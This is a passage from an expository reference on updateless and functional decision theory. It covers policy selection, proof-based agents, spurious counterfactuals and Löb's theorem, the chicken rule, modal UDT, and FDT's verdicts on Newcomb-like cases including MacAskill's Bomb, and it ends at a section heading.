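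With one red ball and one white ball, the whole calculation fits in a few lines. There are two possible orders, red–white and white–red, and the agent gives each a weight of one half. Its input is the list of balls drawn so far, so it might have to answer three inputs:

- a is its stated probability of red before any draw
- b is its stated probability of red after seeing a red ball
- c is its stated probability of red after seeing a white ball

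In the red–white world the agent scores log a + log(1 − b). In the white–red world it scores log(1 − a) + log c. Its expected score is therefore:

½ [log a + log(1 − b)] + ½ [log(1 − a) + log c]

Suppose the agent has just seen a red ball and must choose b. The white–red world never calls S with this input, and its half of the formula doesn't depend on b, so the agent can ignore that half and maximise ½ log(1 − b). The best value is b = 0, which assigns zero probability to the next ball being red. Similar reasoning gives c = 1. For a, both worlds matter, and ½ log a + ½ log(1 − a) is highest at a = ½.

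A Bayesian who updated on each draw would give the same answers. After seeing red, she would lower the probability of the white–red world to 0 and raise the other's to 1. The UDT1 agent leaves both weights at one half, but multiplying every option's score by one half doesn't change which option is best. With logarithms to base 2, the agent scores −1 in either order, while an agent that ignored the draws and said ½ each time would score −2.

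The full urn works the same way. After any sequence of draws, the best prediction is the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. In Dai's sample run, the first two balls were red, and the predictions went from 1/2 to 4/9 to 3/8.

So the blackjack player can ignore the hands it wasn't dealt, as long as nothing in those deals depends on how it plays this hand. In general, UDT1 agrees with ordinary updating when the output for an input matters only in worlds where the agent receives that input. Counterfactual mugging does not meet this condition, because Omega's payment after tails depends on the agent's output for heads.

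### Two copies that must choose differently

In February 2010, Dai found a problem that UDT1 doesn't reliably solve. Omega tells the agent that it has just been copied and that the copies are numbered 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and chooses A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

Copy 1 has to work out what copy 2 would return if copy 1 returned A. Suppose it concludes that copy 2 would return A as well. The problem treats the two letters alike, so copy 1 must also conclude that copy 2 would match a B, and both outputs appear to pay nothing. If it concludes instead that copy 2 would always return the opposite letter, both outputs appear to pay $10. The copy has no reason to prefer either, so it might as well take A. But the other copy reasons the same way and also takes A, so they get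 nothing.

Making the agent uncertain about its copy's choice doesn't help. If it thinks the other copy is equally likely to choose either letter, then A and B each have an expected payoff of $5 and tie again. Breaking the tie alphabetically would again lead both copies to choose A. If each copy flipped its own coin instead, they would choose different letters half the time, for an average of $5 each.

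UDT1 can win with a suitable mathematical intuition. Suppose the intuition assumes on input 1 that the other copy will choose B, and on input 2 that the other copy will choose A. Copy 1 then expects $10 from A and nothing from B, while copy 2 expects the opposite. They choose A and B respectively, each gets $10, and both expectations are correct.

But someone who builds this intuition into the agent has solved the problem for it. A mathematical intuition should be a general procedure that can examine any world program. Nothing in this program favors A over B for copy 1, and the mirror-image intuition would work equally well.

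Most people would easily solve the problem by matching 1 with A and 2 with B, and hoping that the copy did the same. This works because they start with a plan for both numbers. Dai accepted that the right choice could be found, but he wanted to know whether an agent could find it purely by considering how its output bears on the outputs of its other instances, and in this case it apparently can't.

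### Choosing a whole policy

Dai's repair, UDT1.1, makes the agent start with such a plan. A policy is a function f that assigns an output to every input the agent might receive. Before considering its actual input, the agent scores each policy:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

M(f, E) is now the probability that the world programs would run as E describes if the agent implemented f. The agent finds the best policy, f*, and then looks up what f* assigns to X. As McAllister points out, an agent that remembers f* never has to repeat the expected-utility calculation, because it doesn't depend on the input.

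The two copies have four policies to compare:

| Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

There is still a tie, but both tied policies win. If the copies break it alphabetically, they both select the policy "A on 1, B on 2", so copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B. The tie-breaking rule that made UDT1 fail works here because the copies apply it before taking their different numbers into account.

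The repair relies on both copies having the same code and preferences. Two agents with different code might list the policies in different orders and break the tie in opposite ways. Dai found the example discouraging for the harder problem of agents who want different things, because considering logical dependence had failed even among copies of a single agent.

Dai explained that he had assumed the best overall strategy would somehow emerge if the agent chose the best output for each input. His 2009 post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, had come close to policy selection in places. For the urn, it suggests that an agent unable to deduce the best predictions could generate random functions from draws to predictions and see which had the best average score, which is already a search over policies. A commenter under the post proposed that the agent imagine a table, written by a creator with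 unlimited time, that contains the best output for every possible input, and then return the entry for the input it had received. Another commenter called this "pass the buck" decision theory.

### Why the separate choices can go wrong

*UDT1.01 The Story So Far* treats the versions of the agent that receive different inputs as players in a game. They all want the same thing, since each cares about the total over all worlds. But they can still get stuck in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player can improve by changing only their own.

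Suppose the two numbered copies now get $100 each if both choose A, $200 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If each assumes the other will choose A, each does best by also choosing A, so they get $100 each instead of $200. An agent that compares whole policies considers all four combinations and selects B for both copies.

A predictor can make the right output for one input depend on the outputs for all the others. If Omega considers four situations with two actions in each, there are 16 combinations of actions, and Omega can attach any payoff to each combination. An agent that chooses its action in one situation without deciding what to do in the other three may have no good basis for its choice.

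Soares and Fallenstein give a general argument for policy selection. An agent that selects policies can always adopt the policy of conditioning on its observations, if that is the best one available. An agent that always conditions can't imitate every other policy. The policy selector should therefore do at least as well, judged by the prior it starts with. (If the prior is badly wrong, the policy it recommends may be bad too.)

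A blackmail problem illustrates this. A researcher who can predict the agent from its source code has a computer virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent would pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so an agent that conditions on seeing the virus will pay, and the researcher releases it. An agent that selects policies compares the costs of paying and refusing before the virus appears. It chooses to refuse because a policy of paying costs $100 million, while a policy of refusing costs nothing, since the researcher won't release the virus.

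Policy selection is only one part of UDT1.1, and an agent can combine it with CDT. Such an agent refuses in this blackmail case, but not if the researcher obtained its original code before it could commit itself. CDT then holds the researcher's prediction fixed, as it does Omega's in Newcomb's problem, so the agent refuses only if it also takes logical dependence into account. Soares and Fallenstein trace policy selection to the philosopher David Gauthier in 1994 and mention a procedure similar to Dai's that Meacham proposed in 2010.

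### How many policies are there?

UDT1 compares a few outputs for one input, while UDT1.1 compares every possible policy, where a policy specifies an output for every possible input. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* calculates how long this search takes for an agent that makes one observation and takes one action at each of n steps. If there are |O| possible observations, there are roughly |O|ⁿ histories in which the agent may have to act. With |A| actions available each time, the number of policies is about |A| raised to the power |O|ⁿ. Because n is in an exponent of an exponent, the search takes double-exponential time.

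Suppose there are two possible observations and two actions, and the agent acts once before observing anything. With three steps there are 7 histories and 2⁷ = 128 policies. Five steps give 31 histories and about 2.1 billion policies, and ten steps give 1,023 histories and about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ policies. The agent has to estimate the expected utility of each policy.

The agent also needs an enormous amount of information before it starts. A predictor may react to any part of the policy, so a complete description of the environment has to give the probability of each next observation for every history and every policy. That takes 1,792 probabilities (7 × 128 × 2) in the three-step example and about 133 billion in the five-step example. An updateless agent still depends on all this data about its surroundings, which the designer has put into the prior, usually without explaining where it came from.

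In general, a cleverer search can't avoid checking every policy. For any policy, one can construct an environment that rewards an agent with exactly that policy and punishes all others, so an agent that might be in any of these environments can't rule out a policy without checking it. The post argues that research on UDT stalled at about this point and further progress requires assumptions about what sorts of environments the agent might face.

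If each output makes its own separate contribution to the total, the agent can choose each one separately, as in UDT1, and still arrive at the best policy. This works for the urn because the formula for the expected score splits into three parts, one depending only on a, one only on b, and one only on c. It doesn't work for the two numbered copies, because whether A is a good output for copy 1 depends entirely on what copy 2 does.

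## Can an agent find the consequences of its choice by proof?

UDT1 and UDT1.1 rely on a mathematical intuition that nobody has specified. An agent doesn't need one if it acts only on what it can prove. Checking a proof is mechanical, so a program can find proofs by generating every string of symbols up to some length and keeping those that pass the check. Slepnev built his 2010 agent this way. Whether such an agent takes the best option depends on when it stops searching and the order in which it searches.

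### Slepnev's algorithm

The agent has the source code of world() and of itself. (A program can contain its own source code by a standard trick called quining.) In outline, the algorithm from *What a reduction of “could” could look like* runs:

```
agent():
    best_action = 0
    best_payoff = -infinity
    for each valid proof up to the length limit:
        if it proves "agent() = a implies world() = u"
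           and u > best_payoff:
            best_action = a
            best_payoff = u
    return best_action
```

In Newcomb's problem, the agent needs two short proofs, one that returning 1 yields 1,000,000 and one that returning 2 yields 1,000. Both proofs use only the lines where world() calls agent(), so the agent can find them without examining its own code. It then returns 1 and receives 1,000,000.

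One reader worried that the program would never stop. If world() is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of agent(), an agent that ran world() to see what happens would call itself, that copy would call itself, and so on. Slepnev's agent goes through a finite list of proofs instead of running world(), and then stops. If it finds nothing useful, Slepnev suggested, it could return zero or a random action.

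An agent that searches for proofs long enough is sure to one-box. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, a 2012 post (cousin_it is Slepnev's username), argues this for an agent that looks for proofs of lower bounds of the form "agent() = a implies world() ≥ u". Suppose the search is long enough to find the proof that one-boxing pays at least $1,000,000. The agent takes the action with the highest bound it has found, so that action has a proven bound of at least $1,000,000. Because the agent takes the action, the premise of the implication is true. If the proof system proves only true statements, the agent therefore receives at least $1,000,000, which it can get only by one-boxing.

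The argument leaves open how long is long enough. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) criticizes the limit as a "magic constant" that can't be derived from the world program alone. The guarantee also fails if world() depends on anything besides the agent's output. A world program that inspects the agent's source code, or measures how long it takes to decide, could single out any given algorithm for a worse outcome. Even for Newcomb's problem, going through all proofs in order would take far too long on a real computer. Slepnev agreed that the algorithm was "completely impractical" and said he only wanted to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of itself can still consider alternatives.

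### The five-and-ten problem

An agent could try to avoid the magic constant by searching without a limit and stopping once it has found a payoff for every action. But then it may fail at a very easy choice, between $5 and $10:

```
world():
    if agent() is 5: return 5
    if agent() is 10: return 10
```

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studies an agent that has a list of possible payoffs for each action, which may include payoffs that this world never gives. For each action, the agent goes down the list and keeps only the first payoff that provably follows from the action. It then takes the action with the highest kept payoff. To keep the example simple, suppose the agent can always find out whether a statement has a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

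The failure depends on Löb's theorem, which concerns how far a proof system can vouch for itself. The theorem says that if PA can prove "if P is provable in PA, then P is true", then PA can prove P. This is odd at first sight, since one might expect PA to endorse all its own proofs in advance. In fact it can do so only for statements that it proves anyway. Write □P for "PA proves P". Then:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

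Now suppose the agent tests a payoff of 5 first for taking the $5, and a payoff of 0 first for taking the $10. This order is part of its code, so PA can prove facts about it. Let P be the statement "agent() = 5". The argument goes as follows:

1. From the code of world(), PA proves that if agent() = 5, then world() = 5. The agent tests this payoff first, so it keeps 5 as the payoff for taking the $5.
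2. Suppose that PA proves agent() = 5.
3. Then PA also proves agent() ≠ 10, because the agent returns only one number.
4. An implication with a false premise is true, so PA proves that if agent() = 10, then world() = 0.
5. The agent tests 0 first for the $10, so it keeps 0 and never gets as far as testing 10.
6. It compares 5 with 0 and returns 5.

So if PA proves that the agent takes the $5, the agent takes the $5. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P, and the supposition in step 2 is true. The agent finds a proof that taking the $10 yields nothing, and it takes the $5.

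None of the proofs contains an error. "If agent() = 10, then world() = 0" is true, but only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and it doesn't take the $10 because it proved this statement. Researchers call such an implication a spurious counterfactual, and its proof a spurious proof.

The argument can't work equally well for both actions, or PA would prove both agent() = 5 and agent() = 10. What breaks the symmetry is the search order, which steps 1 and 5 use to get from "a proof exists" to "the agent acts on it". Benson-Tilsen proves that an agent of this kind makes a choice that depends on just two numbers for each action, its real payoff and the first payoff the agent tests. Applied to this case, with ties going to the $10, the theorem gives results like these:

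| First payoff tested for the $5 | First payoff tested for the $10 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| 0 | 10 | $10 |

The agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tests for the $10 is lower than both 5 and the first payoff it tests for the $5. The second comparison is needed because PA can't prove its own consistency. PA therefore can't rule out that it also proves agent() ≠ 5, in which case the agent would assign the $5 the first payoff it tests for it. The argument for taking the $5 works only if the $5 gets the higher payoff in that case too.

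Slepnev's 2010 agent is safer because it finishes its search. Even if it found a spurious proof that the $10 yields nothing, it would keep searching, find the proof that the $10 yields 10, and act on the higher number. It can go wrong this way only if the search limit is too short for the second proof.

### Telling spurious proofs from real ones

"If the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is obviously a silly statement for the agent to act on, but it is much harder to define "silly" in a way a program can recognize. Readers of Slepnev's 2011 post made several suggestions, most of which he and his colleagues had already discussed on a mailing list.

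One proposal was to compare proof lengths and count a conditional as silly if its shortest proof works by proving that its premise is false or that its conclusion is true regardless. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this test by changing the proof system to make some proofs longer than others, which again allows arguments like the one above. Any guarantee would then depend on fine details of how the system lists its proofs.

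Another suggestion was to accept only conditionals that the agent can prove from world() without looking at its own code. This works for the five-and-ten problem and for the simplest version of Newcomb's problem. But an agent that ignores its own code can't recognize that a differently written program, such as Omega's agent2(), returns the same output as it does. Recognizing this was a major reason for using proofs.

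A third was to give the agent a tiny chance of acting at random, so that PA can never prove that it won't take a given action. Slepnev objected that all copies of the agent would have to draw the same random number. If they drew independently, the agent in a prisoner's dilemma between copies would learn what happens when only one copy acts at random, which is the case that CDT considers.

### Taking any action the agent has ruled out

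Nesov's solution doesn't try to recognize spurious proofs. It adds a step before the agent looks for any payoffs:

If PA proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action immediately.

Nesov says he formulated this rule in April 2011. He and Slepnev call it "playing chicken with the universe", and it is also called the "chicken rule" or the "diagonal rule".

Suppose PA proves agent() ≠ 10. Under the rule, the agent then returns 10, so PA has proved something false. This can't happen if PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. (Soundness is stronger than consistency, since a system can prove a false statement without contradicting itself.) For the same reason, if PA is sound, it never proves agent() ≠ 5. The agent checks for such proofs, finds none, and goes on to look for payoffs.

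The check still makes a difference, because it stops the agent from proving two payoffs for the same action. PA proves from the code of world() that taking the $10 yields 10. If PA also proved that taking the $10 yields 0, it would prove that agent() ≠ 10, which it can't. So the agent can find only the real payoff for taking the $10.

The rule blocks step 6 of the argument that led the agent to the $5. If PA proved agent() = 5, it would also prove agent() ≠ 10, and the rule would then make the agent take the $10. PA can therefore no longer show that a proof of agent() = 5 would make the agent take the $5, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

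The drawback is that the agent can't work out in advance what it will do. When there are only two actions, proving that it will take one also proves that it won't take the other. Someone outside can still predict the agent, as in the last few paragraphs, by assuming that PA is sound, which PA itself can't prove.

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unattractive because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. It's also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule or delete it. But the same paper argues that agents of this kind have no other safe strategy. Suppose the agent starts its list for every action with an infinite payoff, or with the highest possible payoff if there is one. If PA proved that the agent won't take some action, PA would also prove that the action leads to this payoff, and the agent would take it. This has the same effect as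 Nesov's rule. An agent that starts lower for some action runs the risk in the table above, because another action with a modest payoff can make it pass over a much better one.

### With a halting oracle

Nesov's rule depends on whether PA proves a statement at all, which no ordinary program can always determine. A program can only search for proofs up to some length, which reintroduces the limit on proof length.

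A deeper difficulty is that if an ordinary program returns 1, PA can prove that it does, since you can turn a complete record of the program's run into a proof. So PA proves that the program doesn't return 2, and hence that returning 2 would yield any payoff you like. In Slepnev's example, a different choice would have made Santa appear. An ordinary agent avoids this problem only because these proofs are too long for it to find before it decides.

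The 2011 post removes both difficulties by giving the agent and the world program access to a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that says correctly whether any given program ever stops. Consider a program that looks for a proof of some statement and stops when it finds one. By asking whether this program stops, the agent learns whether the statement is provable. The agent then has three steps:

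1. If PA proves agent() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a payoff u such that PA proves that agent() = a implies world() = u. If some action has no such payoff, give up (or, in Slepnev's words, "break down and cry because the universe is unfair").
3. Return the action with the highest payoff.

Slepnev uses two lemmas to show that this agent one-boxes. First, PA proves a payoff of 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing, which follows from the code of world(). Second, PA proves no other payoff for either action. If PA proved a payoff of 42 for one-boxing, for example, it would also prove that the agent doesn't one-box. The agent would then one-box in step 1, so PA would be unsound. The agent therefore compares the two real payoffs and one-boxes. The second lemma depends on PA's soundness, so PA can't prove it.

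The oracle lets Slepnev define the best action even though the agent will make only one choice. He defines it as the action that PA proves to be best, and the agent takes that action whenever there is one. PA can't prove which action the agent will take by writing out a record of the run, because it can't reproduce the oracle's answers.

Nobody can build a halting oracle, so this agent is a definition and not something to run. Step 2 is demanding too, since a single action with an unprovable payoff is enough to make the agent give up. One reader suggested counting such an action as worth zero, as long as some other action provably pays more. Slepnev agreed that this would work but didn't want to call the result optimal. Unprovable payoffs often arise in games where the players have different payoffs, and he had no good solution for those. (A later section takes up agents that cooperate by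 proving things about each other.)

### Modal UDT

A later version puts the whole search into a single loop. Soares and Fallenstein state it for policies:

```
for each outcome, from best to worst:
    for each policy:
        if PA proves "the agent follows this policy"
           implies "this outcome occurs":
            return this policy
return the first policy on the list
```

Because the loop begins with the best outcome, it doesn't need a separate chicken rule. In the five-and-ten problem, it first searches for a proof that taking the $5 yields 10. If PA proved this, the agent would take the $5 and get only 5, so PA would have proved a falsehood. The loop next searches for a proof that taking the $10 yields 10, finds one, and returns 10.

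Soares and Fallenstein apply the loop to their blackmail problem, in the version where the researcher obtains the agent's original code before the agent can commit itself. The agent can lose nothing, $100 million or $150 million. Losing nothing doesn't follow from paying, but it does follow from refusing, because the researcher's copy of the agent then refuses too, so the agent refuses. It doesn't need to be told that the researcher has a copy, because the proof already accounts for the copy's behavior.

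Modal UDT is this search written in provability logic, a small formal language whose only unusual symbol is the box, □, for "PA proves". An agent is a list of formulas, one for each action, each true when the agent takes that action. A decision problem is a similar list, with one formula for each outcome. The problem's formulas can refer to the agent's action directly, just as a world program can call the agent. The agent's formulas can refer to outcomes only inside a box, because the agent can prove things about the world but can't run it. A theorem about such formulas guarantees that every agent takes exactly one action and gets exactly one outcome on every problem.

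### How good is modal UDT?

In early 2015, Benja Fallenstein proved that modal UDT is optimal in a limited sense. The result covers problems in which the agent's outcome provably depends only on its action. Fallenstein calls these problems provably extensional, and they are meant to capture the idea of a fair test. They include the simple version of Newcomb's problem, in which Omega cares whether the agent one-boxes but not how it decides.

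By the theorem, every such problem has a true statement that can be added to PA as an axiom so that modal UDT, searching for proofs in the stronger system, gets the best outcome any agent could get. The axiom used in the proof lists what each action leads to. With it, the agent can prove that the best action leads to the best outcome, so its search stops there if it hasn't stopped already. It can't have stopped at a better outcome, because it would then have received that outcome, and no agent can do better than the best one. It also can't have taken a worse action after proving that it leads to the best outcome, because the extended system is sound.

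This theorem is rather weak on its own, because an agent that starts with the table of payoffs as an axiom already has most of the answer. The follow-up post *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives the agent less help and compares modal UDT with any rival decision theory that can be written in the same language. If modal UDT's proof system can prove which action the rival takes on a problem and what the rival gets, then modal UDT does at least as well. It can prove that copying the rival's action would bring the rival's outcome, so its search stops at that outcome or a better one.

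A comment on that post replaces the special axioms with a general one. PA can't prove its own consistency, but one can add its consistency as an axiom, then add the consistency of the new system, and so on. With enough levels of these axioms, a system can settle every question of the kind these problems raise. The agent then needs no axioms specific to the problem, though it must assume more about the consistency of arithmetic than PA can prove, and the number of levels it needs still depends on the problem.

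No single agent can be optimal on every fair problem. The LessWrong user drnickbone had already shown this with what Fallenstein calls "evil" problems. For any decision theory T, there is a problem whose payoffs depend on what T would do in it. An agent that does the same thing as T gets the second-best outcome, and an agent that does anything else gets the best. T therefore always gets the second-best outcome, while a trivial program that returns a different action does better. Randomizing doesn't help much, because with N options the best outcome can be assigned to the one T is least likely to choose, so T gets it at most one time in N.

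These problems are provably extensional, since two agents that take the same action always get the same outcome, so Fallenstein's theorem applies to them. Modal UDT with a stronger axiom can work out what modal UDT with plain PA would do, choose something else, and get the best outcome. But the stronger agent has an evil problem of its own, and drnickbone's argument shows that no single axiom works for every problem. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only guarantees that each problem has some axiom that works.

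It's debatable how much this counts against the theory. One commenter argued that a rival that beats modal UDT on such a problem isn't wiser and has only computed for longer, since modal UDT could match it if someone told it the result of the rival's calculation. That seems right, but it's an awkward defense because the theory already allows its agents a halting oracle.

The limited guarantee doesn't hold outside the fair problems. If the environment contains a predictor that tries to prove what the agent will do, the outcome depends on whether a proof about the agent exists. Two agents that act alike can then get different outcomes because one is easier to reason about. A stronger proof system doesn't always help. The post *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers an agent that adds another level of consistency at each stage of its search. A program that always returns the same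 action can outperform this agent when the environment predicts by proof. Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem discussed in a later section, has this structure.

### What the proofs leave out

All these agents deduce what follows from a statement about themselves. The same method can give nonsense when applied to another program. Soares and Fallenstein imagine three options, High (worth 3), Medium (worth 2) and Low (worth 1), and a program whose entire code is "return Low". A search for the program's best option should recommend High. But PA easily proves that the program doesn't return Medium, so it also proves that if the program returns Medium, it gets 3. The search may therefore recommend Medium.

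Modal UDT avoids this mistake about its own options because it acts on what the search returns. If PA proved that modal UDT won't choose Medium, the agent might then choose Medium, and PA would have proved something false. The output of "Return Low" doesn't depend on the search, so nothing prevents PA from proving what it will do. Slepnev warned in 2010 that his method explains only an agent's own alternatives, and that an agent reasoning about another agent in the same way would "fail miserably".

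One could reply that "return Low" has no options, just like a rock with "Low" written on it. Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex a program must be to count as an agent, and leave the question open. I think the reply is fair for a rock but not for many more complex programs. For example, we often want to know what a chess program would have achieved with a different move, even when we can prove which move it makes.

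Proof also fails when the world is uncertain, because an action may have no provable outcome. The agent can instead use probabilities to calculate how much utility to expect given each action. This leads to a problem like that of spurious proofs. An agent that knows too much about itself will give some of its actions a probability of zero, and a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined. The agent could play chicken here too, by taking any action to which it assigns probability zero. But Benson-Tilsen points out that in one leading framework for probabilities over mathematical statements, this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

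Giving each action a small real chance doesn't solve the problem either. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that takes the best action only if cosmic rays have disrupted its hardware. Conditional on taking that action, it should expect to be damaged, and it would pay a good deal to have itself reset. This conditional probability is well defined, but it reflects what would have caused the action, when the agent needs to know what the action would lead to.

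Another gap is that Slepnev's agent has to start with the full source code of a world that contains it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts Alexei, who acts on his world from outside, with Emmy, who is part of hers. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't store an accurate, detailed model of it, let alone prove theorems about one.

There is still no general account of logical counterfactuals, that is, of what would be true if a given computation had a different output, regardless of who is asking. Such an account would have to specify which laws of logic to suspend when we suppose that a program returns something it doesn't, and how far the change spreads to other programs. Soares and Fallenstein think a theory of logical uncertainty might help, but they aren't sure a satisfactory account exists, or even that the questions are meaningful.

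## What does the approach recommend in Newcomb-like cases, and is it rational?

Applying FDT to a short philosophical puzzle doesn't require a general theory of logical counterfactuals, because the puzzle's author specifies what depends on what. Philosophers have therefore argued mostly about FDT's recommendations. Agents who follow them do better than agents who follow CDT and EDT in several well-known cases, but in one notorious case they choose to burn to death.

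### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares write FDT in the same form as its two rivals. Let F be the agent's decision function and x its input. Then:

FDT: choose the act that maximises Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) × U(o)

Causal decision theory intervenes on the act, whereas functional decision theory intervenes on the output of F, the agent's decision algorithm. Changing that output changes the agent's act, what every copy of the agent does, and what a predictor with a good model of F expects. Everything that doesn't depend on F stays fixed.

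FDT and UDT usually agree, but FDT keeps TDT's surgery on the graph, while UDT conditions on the output. The formula above compares single outputs, whereas UDT1.1 compares whole policies, so the formula does no better than UDT1 in Dai's case of two numbered copies. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that compares policies, but that this makes no difference in their cases. UDT explicitly forbids updating on observations. An FDT agent needs the same rule in some of the cases below, because an agent that had conditioned on seeing a full box would count the box as full whatever F returned.

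### Five cases

In the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes, and the large one contains the million. Omega puts the million there only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it, will leave the $1,000 behind.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, the agent is dying in a desert. A driver who is good at reading people will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 once they arrive. He can't make her pay. She is now in the city, at a cash machine.

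The blackmail case resembles the computer virus case but is simpler. A blackmailer has information whose publication would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each. She can start a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000, and she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent has just received her letter.

| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
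| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box | The choice doesn't cause the prediction, but it is evidence of it, and the prediction depends on F |
| Transparent boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box | The agent can see the million, so the choice is no longer evidence about it |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | The agent is already safe, but the driver's forecast depended on what F returns in the city |
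| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke | Smoking is evidence of the lesion, but the lesion doesn't depend on the act or on F |
| Blackmail | Pay | Pay | Refuse | The threat has already arrived, but whether it arrives depends on what F returns |

The smoking lesion is the cancer gene case from the start of this reference. The EDT entry leaves out the reply about cravings. FDT gives the same recommendation as EDT in the original Newcomb's problem and the same recommendation as CDT in the smoking lesion, but it differs from both when the agent can already see the result of the prediction.

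### Two of the cases in numbers

Yudkowsky and Soares make the driver 99% accurate and count death as a loss of $1,000,000. An agent that pays in the city has a 99% chance of a rescue that costs her $1,000, and a 1% chance that the driver misreads her and leaves her to die. An agent that refuses survives only if he misreads her. The expected losses are:

Pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

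Refuse: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

An FDT agent compares these two numbers and pays. A CDT or EDT agent at the cash machine compares a loss of $1,000 with no loss and refuses, so such agents rarely get to the city. Paying has the lower expected loss whenever the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03%, which is barely better than chance.

In the blackmail case, the predictor's accuracy matters much more. Let r be the chance that the blackmailer predicts the agent correctly, whether the agent pays or refuses. A payer receives the letter with probability r and then loses $1,000. A refuser receives it with probability 1 − r and then loses $1,000,000:

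Pay: $1,000r

Refuse: $1,000,000(1 − r)

If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, as Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate, agents who pay lose $1,000 and agents who refuse lose nothing. At 99% accuracy, payers lose $990 on average and refusers lose $10,000, so an FDT agent pays like everyone else. Refusing is better only when the accuracy is above about 99.9%. The result depends on how often the blackmailer threatens people who won't pay, so a careless blackmailer who threatens everybody can extract money from FDT agents too.

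### Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill presented the best-known objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and an agent who takes it will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would take the right one, and she wrote a note explaining this. If she had predicted that the agent would take the left box, she would have kept it empty. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again.

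An FDT agent takes the left box. If F returns "right", she loses $100 for certain. If F returns "left", she has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death. If she would pay up to L dollars to avoid that death, the left box is better as long as L × 10⁻²⁴ is less than 100, or L is less than 10²⁶. If she values her life at $10 million, the risk costs her a tiny fraction of a cent. But this calculation treats the bomb as a remote possibility, even though she can see it.

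Some defenders of FDT reply that the story describes the one case in a trillion trillion where the policy goes wrong, and that we should judge a policy by all the cases. Anyone who could sign a binding contract before the prediction would commit to taking the left box, and the FDT agent acts as if she had signed. But she didn't sign anything. It may be wise to bind yourself to a course of action, but that doesn't show that you should follow it when you are free not to. And because the other cases are only hypothetical, the agent's burning doesn't save anyone $100.

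Another reply is that a real person in this position should doubt the story. If she is about to take the left box, the note is almost certainly wrong about her, so she might suspect a trick. In MacAskill's version the predictor simulates the agent, so she might also wonder whether she is the simulation. This reply changes the case without answering it. We can stipulate that the predictor carefully studied her brain instead of simulating her, and that she trusts what she sees.

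Defenders of FDT therefore have to accept its recommendation in Bomb. The transparent-box case has the same structure, but many people find it easier to accept leaving the visible $1,000 behind because the loss is small. Paying the driver is more attractive still, perhaps because being someone who pays saved the hitchhiker's life. The agent in Bomb gets nothing for being someone who takes the left box. That may explain why Bomb feels so different from the hitchhiker case, but it doesn't affect what FDT recommends, just as the way the coin landed doesn't affect what UDT recommends in counterfactual mugging.

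### Which algorithm does a brain run?

MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the minus sign means the same thing abroad, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer. If the foreign convention is the reverse of ours, the two calculators do the same sums and display the answers differently. The foreign calculator's circuits are the same in either case. If FDT requires a fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm, it may have no definite recommendation.

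This example is a weaker objection than it looks. An FDT agent only needs to be able to infer one display from the other, and someone who knows how both machines work can do that on either reading. Dai's logical consequences already included subroutines whose outputs differ from those of S but are related to them.

The difficulty returns when the agent has to say what F is. For a person, F might be a rule of thumb for simple problems about money, or it might be her whole deliberation, including a headache she gets halfway through. If a predictor knows the rule of thumb but nothing about the headache, his forecast depends on the first F but perhaps hardly at all on the second. The theory doesn't specify which one she should use.

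MacAskill adds that many predictors wouldn't model the agent's reasoning. If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, a predictor could do well by asking where people come from. An FDT agent who knows this should take both boxes, because her nationality doesn't depend on F. MacAskill objects that FDT therefore doesn't recommend one-boxing in most versions of the problem that motivated it. He also finds it implausible that the right choice could suddenly flip as the predictor's method gradually changes from asking about nationality to modelling the agent's brain, while its accuracy stays the same.

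The flip is less strange than it sounds, because dependence comes in degrees. In Newcomb's problem, let a be the chance of a full box if F returns "one box" and b the chance if it returns "two boxes". One-boxing is better when a − b is more than 0.001. As the predictor's method changes, the expected payoffs become equal and then reverse order, so the agent's choice hardly matters at the point where the recommendation flips. But she still needs a way to estimate a − b, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't provide one.

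### Schwarz's critique

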